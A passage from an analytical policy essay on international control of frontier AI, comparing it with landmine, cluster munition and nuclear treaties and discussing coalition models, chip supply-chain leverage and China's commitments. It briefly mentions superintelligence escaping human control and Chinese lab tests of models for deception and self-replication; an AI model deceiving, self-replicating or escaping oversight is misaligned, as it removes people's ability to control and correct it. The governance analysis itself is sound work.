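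### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia. Finland had joined in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. It now plans to buy a million new ones for about €100 million, with production due to start in 2028. Poland wants almost 15 million, and its officials have said it might export some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

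The five countries could leave easily because a member can withdraw six months after giving notice, unless it is at war. Ukraine is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this, but Ukraine has continued to make and use mines. The members' annual meeting expressed "regret" at the five departures. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought that statement too weak.

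Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, is one of the two leaders behind the September call for control of frontier AI. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) points out that Stubb justified leaving the mine ban by referring to Russia, which had never joined it. The same argument could defeat an AI agreement without the United States and China.

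The comparison is fair but incomplete. Finland gave up a weapon that its neighbour kept, but it has no frontier model to give up. It would be tempted to leave an AI agreement later, if Europe built its own frontier models, as Finland and Estonia want. A threatening neighbour also does not always make a country leave a treaty. Norway, the call's other sponsor, borders Russia too and is still a member of the mine ban.

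### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, and those that fail to explode on landing remain dangerous, much like landmines. The United States and Russia had blocked a ban in a forum that required consensus, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. Forty-six of the 49 that came agreed to work for a ban, and the treaty was open for signature by December 2008.

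The Convention on Cluster Munitions influenced countries outside it partly through commerce. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced that it would stop, citing weak orders and difficulty getting exports approved. The US government kept its stocks, however, and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

The nuclear ban is the closest of the three to a middle-power agreement on frontier AI, because its members renounced a technology that they did not have. At the United Nations, 122 states voted for it in 2017, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and there is no sign that any has reduced its arsenal because of it. Campaigners argue that it has strengthened the taboo against nuclear weapons. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* suggests a link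 between the ban and a January 2022 joint statement by the five permanent members of the Security Council that nobody can win a nuclear war. The statement is weak evidence of a stronger taboo, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, and Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the 2022 statement.

### Stigma and frontier AI

A ban gives campaigners a simple standard that they can apply to both members and non-members. A government that breaks it may lose the goodwill of allies and voters, and a manufacturer may lose customers or investors. This worked fairly well for landmines because anyone could understand the harm from a photograph and most armies could manage without the weapons.

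Frontier AI is much harder to stigmatise. The same model can break into a hospital's network and help its staff write software, and a dangerous training run leaves no visible victims. A narrower rule might work better. Most people would readily condemn a company that released a model knowing it could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Companies may also be more sensitive to stigma than governments, as Textron's decision suggests. But cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business, while frontier models are central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so stigma is more likely to change how they test and release models than to make them stop building them.

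Writers on military AI have mostly drawn procedural lessons from the landmine ban. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that nine years of talks on autonomous weapons in the consensus forum had failed, and that willing states should negotiate elsewhere. World Politics Review argues that the failed talks have some value because campaigners can use them to recruit governments for a later treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* similarly recommends that middle powers themselves continue the series of military AI summits that the Netherlands began in 2023, while still inviting the United States and China.

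This advice explains how a coalition can get a strong text, but not whether the text would affect countries outside the coalition. Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that arms control has succeeded only between equals. The landmine ban is a partial counterexample, since American restraint lasted for more than two decades without a matching promise from Russia. But the United States had so many other weapons that it gave up little by this restraint, and it would give up far more by showing restraint in frontier AI.

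### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett has a more general explanation of why ambitious treaties attract few members. No world government can force a country to join, so an agreement lasts only if each member does better by staying in and each outsider does better by staying out. Barrett first published the result in 1994, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives a simple version.

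Suppose twenty identical countries can each pay 3.5 to take some action, such as cutting pollution. Each action gives every country, including the one that acts, a benefit of 1. If *z* countries act, each of them gets *z* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *z*. A country acting alone would lose 2.5, so none does. If all twenty acted, each would gain 16.5.

If some countries sign a treaty, they can decide together whether to act. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by acting, so they would do nothing. Four members would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they would act, and the sixteen countries outside the treaty would get 4 each.

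The group of four is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining three stop acting, and the one that left gets nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth country would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 by staying out. A larger treaty would lose members. With ten members, each gets 6.5, but a member that left would get 9, because the other nine would still find it worthwhile to act.

Changing the cost of acting changes the size of the stable group:

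| Cost of acting | Members of the stable coalition | Gain to each country if all twenty act | Share of the possible total gain that the coalition achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 18.5 | 10% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 16.5 | 20% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 50% |
| 19.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 100% |

All twenty countries join only in the last case, when cooperation brings little gain. Barrett concludes that treaties can attract almost every country when the gains are small, but only a few when the gains are large. The main difficulty is getting countries to join. Making members keep their promises is easier, because a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving will also stop it from cheating.

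The landmine ban has 162 members even though it has no penalty for staying out. Many of those countries had little use for mines, so they gave up little by joining. Five of Russia's neighbours left the treaty after the invasion of Ukraine made mines seem more valuable to them.

The model's exact numbers depend on its assumptions, including that all countries are alike. Karp and Simon (2012) warned in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that economists had based their consensus about small coalitions on particular examples.

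### Nordhaus's club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed penalising countries that stay out. In the example, a country that joins pays 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own action, so joining costs it a net 2.5. A penalty of at least 2.5 on every outsider therefore leaves a country no worse off joining than staying out. With a penalty of 3 and all twenty countries inside, each gets 16.5. A country that left would get 19 − 3 = 16, so every country stays and none has to pay the penalty.

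*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) applied this to climate change. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton, and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out. The paper found that low tariffs could produce a large and stable club for carbon prices of up to $50 per ton. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour 2025) estimates that such a club could achieve 33–68% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would. Carbon border taxes that did not penalize countries for staying out would achieve only 3.4%.

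The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows that the idea can work. It restricts trade with non-members, and nearly every country has joined. Barrett adds that the treaty started from an unusually good position, because industrial countries would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals even if nobody else had.

A club needs a certain size before its penalty is large enough to make outsiders join. If each member could impose a penalty of only 0.2 on an outsider, twelve members would impose 2.4, which is too little. Once thirteen had joined, the others would do better to join too. A small coalition could therefore fail where a larger one with the same rules would grow to include everyone.

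Nordhaus also requires that members be able to penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. His tariffs meet this condition because they somewhat benefit the countries that impose them. But a coalition that refused to buy frontier models would lose useful products and might face American retaliation.

### How frontier AI differs from the model

Every country in Barrett's example contributes equally to the problem, whereas nearly all the leading frontier AI developers are in two countries. If the other eighteen countries in the example promised not to build dangerous models, they would give up very little and barely reduce the risk. Their coalition would be stable because no member would have a reason to leave, but a long list of signatories would not be evidence of success. The coalition's success would depend almost entirely on how it affected the two countries outside it.

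The same arithmetic can describe that effect. Suppose that one of the two countries would lose 10 by restraining itself, and that every country, including that one, would gain 1. Restraint would then be worthwhile only if the penalty for refusing were at least 9. Suppose also that each coalition member can contribute 0.75 to the penalty, and that each would lose 0.6 by keeping up the threat, through lost business or strained relations.

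Twelve members could impose a penalty of exactly 9. Each would gain 1 from the powerful outsider's restraint and lose 0.6, for a net gain of 0.4. If one left, the penalty would fall to 8.25 and the restraint would end, so all twelve have a reason to stay. A thirteenth country would rather benefit without helping to impose the penalty. Free-riding therefore returns, but the burden countries now try to avoid is confronting the outsider rather than restraining their own developers.

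In this version, the outsider could also break up the coalition by retaliating. If it raised the cost of membership from 0.6 to more than 1, no member would gain from belonging. A separate deal with just one member would also break up the coalition, because the other eleven could not impose a large enough penalty. A few members beyond the minimum would make the coalition safer, but each extra member would be tempted to let the others do the work.

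Barrett's model also differs in that each additional action helps by the same amount. Restraint by most of the world might achieve little if one country still built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes this argument from the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty probably limited the number of nuclear-armed states, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. The draft treats one superintelligence built by a non-member as a danger comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, and would deny non-members the chips they might use to build it.

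The argument is weaker for other dangers. If half the world's hospitals bought only models that had passed good security tests, those hospitals would be safer whatever the rest bought. Shared incident reports would likewise help the countries that received them. A coalition can therefore justify some measures by the protection they give its own members, even if American and Chinese behaviour does not change.

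Barrett's model is more encouraging about an agreement between the United States and China alone. In the model, two countries can always sustain cooperation, because if either leaves, the other stops cooperating too. The United States and China are not identical, as the model's countries are, and each would need some way to verify that the other was complying. But their agreement would not need the many members that make other global problems so difficult.

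## A proposed middle-power treaty against superintelligence

Barrett's model favours an agreement between the United States and China, but Trager sees little hope at present that the two will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, proposes that middle powers start without them and use trade, and in the last resort force, to make both superpowers stop developing superintelligence. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the paper to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the AI company Conjecture. No government has publicly adopted the plan.

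### Why middle powers would sign

The plan takes its premises from an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. The authors expect such a race to end in one of three ways. The leader becomes able to overpower everyone else, the leader loses control of its AI and humanity dies out or permanently loses power, or rivals who expect to lose start a war to prevent it.

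Middle powers do badly in all of these cases. They cannot win the race, and none of them can stop it alone. They can ally with a superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the ally has to win, avoid a major war and keep control of its AI. Even then, the smaller country has no protection if the ally later decides to ignore its sovereignty.

These are strong assumptions. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones since 2023, so the American lead has not yet compounded in the way the proposal describes. The proposal forecasts this only after AI has automated the main bottlenecks in research, and acknowledges that the future is much harder to predict if progress stalls before then. A government that thinks a stall is likely has little reason to join such a demanding treaty.

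### How the treaty would work

Amadori and colleagues propose roughly the following sequence:

1. Countries sign, but the treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then they can show that they are willing without provoking a superpower.
2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of AI services from them.
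3. The treaty sets red lines for AI research and attaches a penalty to each. The penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members impose them together, which spreads the cost of retaliation.
4. Members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and may claim a right of self-defence against it.
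5. As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive. Eventually one superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last ones outside would face isolation.
6. Everyone accepts a system of limits and inspections. The authors did not design their own, and suggest using six articles of a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Because of the double threshold in the first step, large developing countries would decide whether the treaty took effect. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of world GDP at market exchange rates, but only about 9% of the world's people. The twenty countries whose leaders signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call at its launch have roughly 15% of GDP and 6% of people, so the treaty would not take effect even if all of them joined. The EU and India together would just pass both tests. The main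 request of large developing countries in AI diplomacy has been for more access to AI, which the second step would reduce.

The thresholds also don't reflect countries' roles in the AI chip supply chain. A coalition of the EU and India would include the Dutch company ASML, but not the Taiwanese factories that make most AI chips or the South Korean factories that make the memory for those chips.

The fourth step is the hardest to defend. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and a group of states cannot extend that right against outsiders by agreeing that research counts as an attack. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would risk war with a nuclear power, which is one of the outcomes the treaty is supposed to prevent. The threat is therefore not very credible, at least from the countries likely to join first.

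The plan also has a timing problem. Its authors accept that leaders who believe superintelligence is close may tolerate enormous temporary losses to get it, so even full isolation might not stop them. Economic pressure would work best well before then, when most governments are not yet frightened enough to use it. A superpower could also break up the coalition by offering members separate deals. One author has conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested heavy penalties for members that defect.

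### The draft that starts from Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI believes that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with power or special leverage over AI could join the council later.

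The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the draft's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into AI algorithms, because better methods make the same amount of computing power more useful every year. It provides for interviews and whistleblower protection to reveal secret work.

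Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and move them into monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. If a country or company still moved towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy hardware.

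One reason to start with the two superpowers is that, by the draft's estimate, a joint pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, while an American pause would gain about six months before the leading Chinese company did. Another is that together they could probably bring in almost everyone else, because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on one or both of them for trade and technology.

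This belief also underlies MIRI's argument that a ban can work even if some countries don't join. MIRI concedes that outsiders cause problems even when they are not building superintelligence. Members have to pay to monitor them, researchers may move there, and members' own companies will complain about competitors with fewer rules. But outsiders can do little without chips, and the chips they already have will wear out. Members could offer newcomers supervised use of their computing power, and make it illegal for their own citizens to help with banned research abroad.

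The argument is persuasive for a coalition that includes both superpowers, but much of it fails for one that includes neither. Middle powers have little computing power to offer countries that join. Most of the researchers they would want to stop from moving abroad already work in California. They also cannot subject American chips to inspection, so they would be trying to deny chips to the countries that own most of the world's supply.

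Other advocates of slower development also start with the superpowers. A July 2026 plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China over perhaps a decade. Miotti himself now wants the United States to lead by banning superintelligence at home and working with other countries on an international agreement, as he wrote in a June essay in Persuasion.

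In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti welcomed a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to champion an international ban. Amadori has since reported that more than 70 British politicians support a British-led agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill with similar aims. If Congress passed such a bill, middle powers would be supporting American policy, which is much easier than forcing a policy on Washington.

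### Who makes what in the chip supply chain

A coalition of middle powers would struggle to isolate the American economy, but it might include companies that the American AI industry cannot do without. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

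| Country | Companies | Product | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on chips | None |
| Germany | Zeiss and Trumpf | Mirrors for those machines, and the lasers that power their light source | None in commercial use |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Almost all leading AI chips, and much of the packaging that joins them to memory | Samsung and Intel, with far less output |
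| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Micron, an American company |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron; JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu; Lasertec; Ajinomoto | Machines that coat wafers for EUV printing; the light-sensitive coatings; mask inspection machines; insulating film for chip packages | Few or none at the most advanced level |

These positions are hard to copy. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades turning EUV from a research project into a production machine. China has been trying to reproduce each step, but MIRI describes its progress as slow.

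### How quickly a cut-off would hurt

How quickly a coalition could affect American AI companies by withholding supplies would depend on the product. If TSMC and the Korean memory makers stopped deliveries, American companies would run short of new AI chips within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing chip factories would keep running and only their expansion would suffer. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would have a faster effect because the machines need constant maintenance. But most of the factories that use them are in Taiwan and South Korea, so this would mainly hurt two possible members of the coalition.

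American companies would also keep the chips they already have. Suppose a country's AI computing power has been doubling every year and each chip lasts five years. If all deliveries stopped, its supply would change as follows:

| Years after the cut-off | Compared with the day of the cut-off | Compared with continued doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 48% |
| 2 | 90% | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 10% |
| 4 | 52% | 3% |

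The United States would lose its expected growth in computing power almost at once, which would alarm investors who had paid for that growth in advance. But it would still have three-quarters of its computing power after three years. Even 100,000 H100 chips can carry out 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% of their top speed, and American companies own millions of chips of that class. They could keep training frontier models throughout the embargo, and better algorithms would make each model more capable than the last.

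A cut-off would thus seriously threaten the AI industry's finances but do little to stop it from building something dangerous in the next two or three years. It would suit a government that believes superintelligence is a decade away. MIRI's draft would put existing chips under inspection, which requires the consent of the countries that have them.

Amadori and colleagues want the same penalties for everyone, but these would affect China differently. Washington and its allies already deny Chinese companies the best chips and chipmaking machines, so a coalition has less left to withhold from them. If the embargo slowed American developers much more than Chinese ones, it could produce a new leader instead of halting development.

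### American law and American parts

American export law covers many foreign products made with American technology or software. In 2020 Washington used it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The United States can use this law to block sales by ASML or TSMC, but cannot easily use it to force them to sell. The Dutch government already decides whether ASML may export its most advanced machines, and it could refuse licences for exports to the United States without American permission.

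However, the United States could respond by withholding its own technology. ASML's EUV light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix rely on machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers around the world use software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. Nvidia designs most AI chips, so even a coalition that controlled every chip factory in Taiwan and South Korea would not have the right to make those chips, its most useful product. Each side could stop the other from producing advanced chips, but the coalition would suffer sooner because it has far fewer AI chips in reserve.

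Its members would also lose their best customers. North American companies account for roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. The governments with the most leverage over AI chips are among those most vulnerable in a dispute with the United States, and security may matter more to them than money. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and Germany, Japan and South Korea host American troops.

Judging by their recent diplomacy, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are far from such a quarrel. Each signed one or both of the autumn's calls, neither of which mentions withholding chips. Germany and the Netherlands would also need the rest of the EU to carry out much of the plan, because one member cannot ban American AI services by itself.

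Past attempts to use supply chains as leverage have had mixed results. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks and finding other suppliers, and South Korea began to make more of the materials itself. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. China had more success in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, which are essential for many magnets. Within weeks, the United States agreed to suspend some of its trade measures in return for a truce. But China is a superpower whose government can accept large losses, and it wanted limited concessions. A middle-power coalition would be asking the United States to give up what its government regards as the most important technology.

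Belfield would use the same supply chain to attract countries instead of punishing them. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the best chips. The agreement would give smaller states a good reason to regulate, but it could not be used against the United States because it builds on American export controls.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks that Amadori and colleagues are honest about what it would take for middle powers to stop superintelligence, and that these requirements show why it won't happen. Their plan has no way out once begun, needs commitment from countries with very different politics, and would let any member gain a lot by deserting. He agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but considers it economically suicidal to use. He also sees no way that an American government of either party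 would let other countries decide how it develops AI.

He believes the attempt does harm even if it fails. American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss it as a foreign import, and governments in middle powers stop listening to safety advocates who ask them to sacrifice national interests for a global cause. He would rather those advocates helped their own countries prepare. Middle powers could build defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, since criminals are likely to target their rich and poorly protected populations. They also need a plan for the economic shock, because a country without AI companies cannot tax the profits when foreign AI replaces its workers.

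His advice is sound for those dangers. Good cyberdefences make a hospital safer whatever AI developers in California do, and a government can pay for them without anyone else's consent. But his advice offers much less protection against the danger that Amadori and colleagues care about most, a superintelligence escaping human control, because better-defended hospitals would hardly matter then. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely such an escape is and how soon it might happen. If it is likely, even a plan with poor odds may be worth trying, provided that it doesn't make matters worse, but if it is unlikely, the cost of an embargo is unjustifiable.

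Lord Hunt, a British peer, disagrees with Leicht about national interest. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that no country benefits from losing control of AI inside its own armed forces, and that Britain should lead efforts to pause the most advanced work. He concedes that this is a bad time for global agreements, but points out that governments have agreed on contentious subjects before. His argument is a reason a superpower might accept a pause that other countries proposed, but it doesn't show how those countries could impose one.

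Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a more practical response. Besides the joint market rules discussed earlier, they want middle powers to arrive at the Geneva summit in June 2027 with a common agenda and clear red lines for frontier AI, according to PYMNTS. Their approach uses the same kind of leverage as the proposed treaty, but on a scale that a government could survive politically. It would require companies to accept tests and audits without requiring anyone to abandon superintelligence.

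Leicht expected governments to have no energy for global missions. Since he wrote, leaders from dozens of countries have called for control of frontier AI, and Britain wants to make it a theme of its G20 presidency, which weakens that part of his case. But none of them has threatened to withhold anything from the United States. This supports another part of his case, since governments seem unwilling to make sacrifices for the restraint they ask for.

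Leicht concedes that this could change if AI damaged middle powers badly enough in the next few years. Those with chip companies might then feel forced to use their leverage. He considers this a dangerous source of instability that better preparation would help avoid. Amadori and colleagues think that such desperation would come too late, and that a treaty agreed in advance would at least make the response orderly.

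Forethought, a research organisation, favours a third course, a version of the Vassal's Wager in which middle powers side with the United States but bargain for something in return. They would ask for guaranteed access to frontier AI and, later, for safeguards so that an American superintelligence would refuse to help crush them. One idea for enforcing this is to put American data centres where other countries could easily attack them. The plan would be far less burdensome than an embargo, but it would do nothing to prevent loss of control of AI, and countries would need to secure the terms while the United States still needed their help.

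### What the treaty is for and how it ends

A ban on superintelligence could last for decades, and governments will want to know how they can leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke of ETH Zurich (2026), surveys earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. It found that none of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate withdrawal by dissatisfied members.

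Finke assumes a treaty, signed by NATO members and China, that limits the computing power used in training. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so members need to decide when they can safely raise the limit, which requires agreeing on why they imposed it. A government worried about losing control of AI might accept a higher limit once researchers could reliably make AI do what people intend. A government worried about unemployment would not, and one worried about American domination might accept it only when it had a share in the technology.

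*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* appeals to fears of both extinction and domination, which creates a particular difficulty for a middle-power coalition. If Washington offered a few members a real share in its AI, those that had joined out of fear of domination could leave satisfied, but the danger of losing control of AI would remain the same.

Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing the limit:

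- **A fixed date** is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it says little about whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse would also spend the last year preparing to race.
- **A judgement by experts** could track the danger more closely. Governments might not want to hand over the decision, though, and experts do not yet agree on what evidence would be enough.
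- **A period without serious AI incidents** is weak evidence, because models held below the limit may be harmless when larger ones would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an incident deliberately.
- **A single global AI project** would remove the pressure to race, but governments would have to create an institution more powerful than many of its members.

He recommends combining a fixed term with conditions for lifting the restrictions. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This would give them time to learn from the restrictions before deciding how to lift them. But any government that dislikes the restrictions could simply block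 agreement and wait for the treaty to end.

Finke and MIRI differ most sharply on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must help neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets for building superintelligence. Other members could still act against the country after it left if it tried to build superintelligence.

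Finke's version, which includes a right to leave, is easier to sign than MIRI's but also easier to exploit. A right to leave can defeat the purpose of a treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Finke includes the right largely because he assumes that an outsider has a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and members would then need to be free to respond. If there were no such outsider, he would leave the clause out.

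Neither version quite fits the middle-power plan, because the most dangerous outsiders are the two countries leading in AI and the members have no frontier models to dismantle. But a departing member could resume trade. If the Netherlands gave four months' notice, ASML could start selling machines again when the notice expired, and the threat would lose much of its force on the day of the announcement. A treaty that relies on supply chains would therefore need long notice periods for the countries under the greatest American pressure to leave. It would also need a clear way for a superpower to end the penalties, such as accepting inspections, because a government has no reason to give in to sanctions that might continue anyway.

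### Building frontier AI together

Some advocates want middle powers to pool their money and build their own frontier AI. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Training a model is a large fixed cost that countries could share, and each could then run copies on its own computers for its own citizens. The essay puts the training cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years.

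The full cost would be much higher, because a developer also needs data centres, staff and many failed experiments. In June 2026 Leicht estimated that an allied project would need about $500 billion over four years and about three million recent Nvidia chips. The EU's five planned gigafactories would together have just over half a million. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford's AI governance researchers, warns that countries need to decide before their dependence deepens. Forethought advises against trying because catching up with the United States would be too hard.

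The project would also depend on American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Leicht suggests that the partners might have to threaten to withhold ASML machines or Korean memory to get the chips. The proposed treaty relies on the same leverage, but this demand is much smaller, because the United States would only have to sell chips to its allies and could keep its own AI programme.

Middle powers that developed AI jointly would gain experts, computing power and a model that no foreign government could switch off. They could use the model to test safety methods and would have more influence in later negotiations. But they would also add another competitor to the race, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence. The partners could reduce this risk by agreeing from the start to stay below a fixed limit and open their data centres to inspection. They would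 then be accepting the rules they wanted others to follow, but their model might never reach the frontier.

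## China's part in frontier AI commitments and the obstacles to it

MIRI proposes a treaty with China as a founder, Amadori and colleagues propose threatening China with isolation, and the governments behind the Norwegian and Finnish Call and the Paris Call went ahead without it. Under any of these approaches, a coalition has to deal with the Chinese government, which plans for loss of control of AI in its own rules but distrusts most foreign proposals for preventing it. China has also founded an international AI organisation, which three of the countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish Call have joined.

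### Why China signs some texts and not others

The Chinese government has not explained why it joined three of the seven main summit texts but not the other four, so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork. Its absence from three of those four is easy to explain, because China did not belong to the group that wrote them. The EU, the United States, eight American allies and Singapore wrote the Bletchley statement on testing, the Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Statement of Intent.

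China's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement looks more like a choice, since Chinese officials took part in the ministers' meeting. The signatories planned to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and agreed to promote outside evaluation of models developed in their own countries. China had more such models than any signatory except the United States. The institutes that would do much of the technical work were also forming a network without China.

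The text China signed at Bletchley discusses catastrophic risk frankly, while those it signed in Paris and New Delhi are mostly about access and development. All three hosts treated China as a full participant, and none asked it to restrain a company or admit a foreign tester. On this record, China is fairly willing to acknowledge a danger but much less willing to accept procedures that other countries have designed.

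Chinese companies have not always followed their government's choices. Zhipu accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on the same day that ten governments adopted a declaration that China did not join. The company sells its models abroad, and being listed with OpenAI and Google was good publicity. Two more Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later, but Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek did not.

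Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework and still had not published one by the end of that year. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, accusing it of helping to modernise China's armed forces. The restriction was unrelated to the Seoul commitments, but other Chinese developers could see that signing them had not protected Zhipu from US export restrictions.

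### Company pledges and domestic rules

Most large Chinese developers made their safety commitments within China. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that these commitments have much in common with the Seoul commitments.

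However, the Chinese companies left out the strictest parts of the Seoul text, which were the commitments to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop developing a model that they could not make safe enough. Researchers in China have since tried to fill this gap. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which it must not cross. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that several had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line.

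Chinese law is stricter than the companies' promises in one respect. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must register its service, and must also pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable.

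China thus already has something like the mandatory testing before release that the signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish Call want. But its tests mainly cover the content of a model's answers. The first group of risks in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, which leaves much the same gap for internal models as the EU's AI Act does.

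Regulators have recently turned to more dangerous kinds of behaviour. In May 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, three government bodies identified "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper actions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said would be the world's first.

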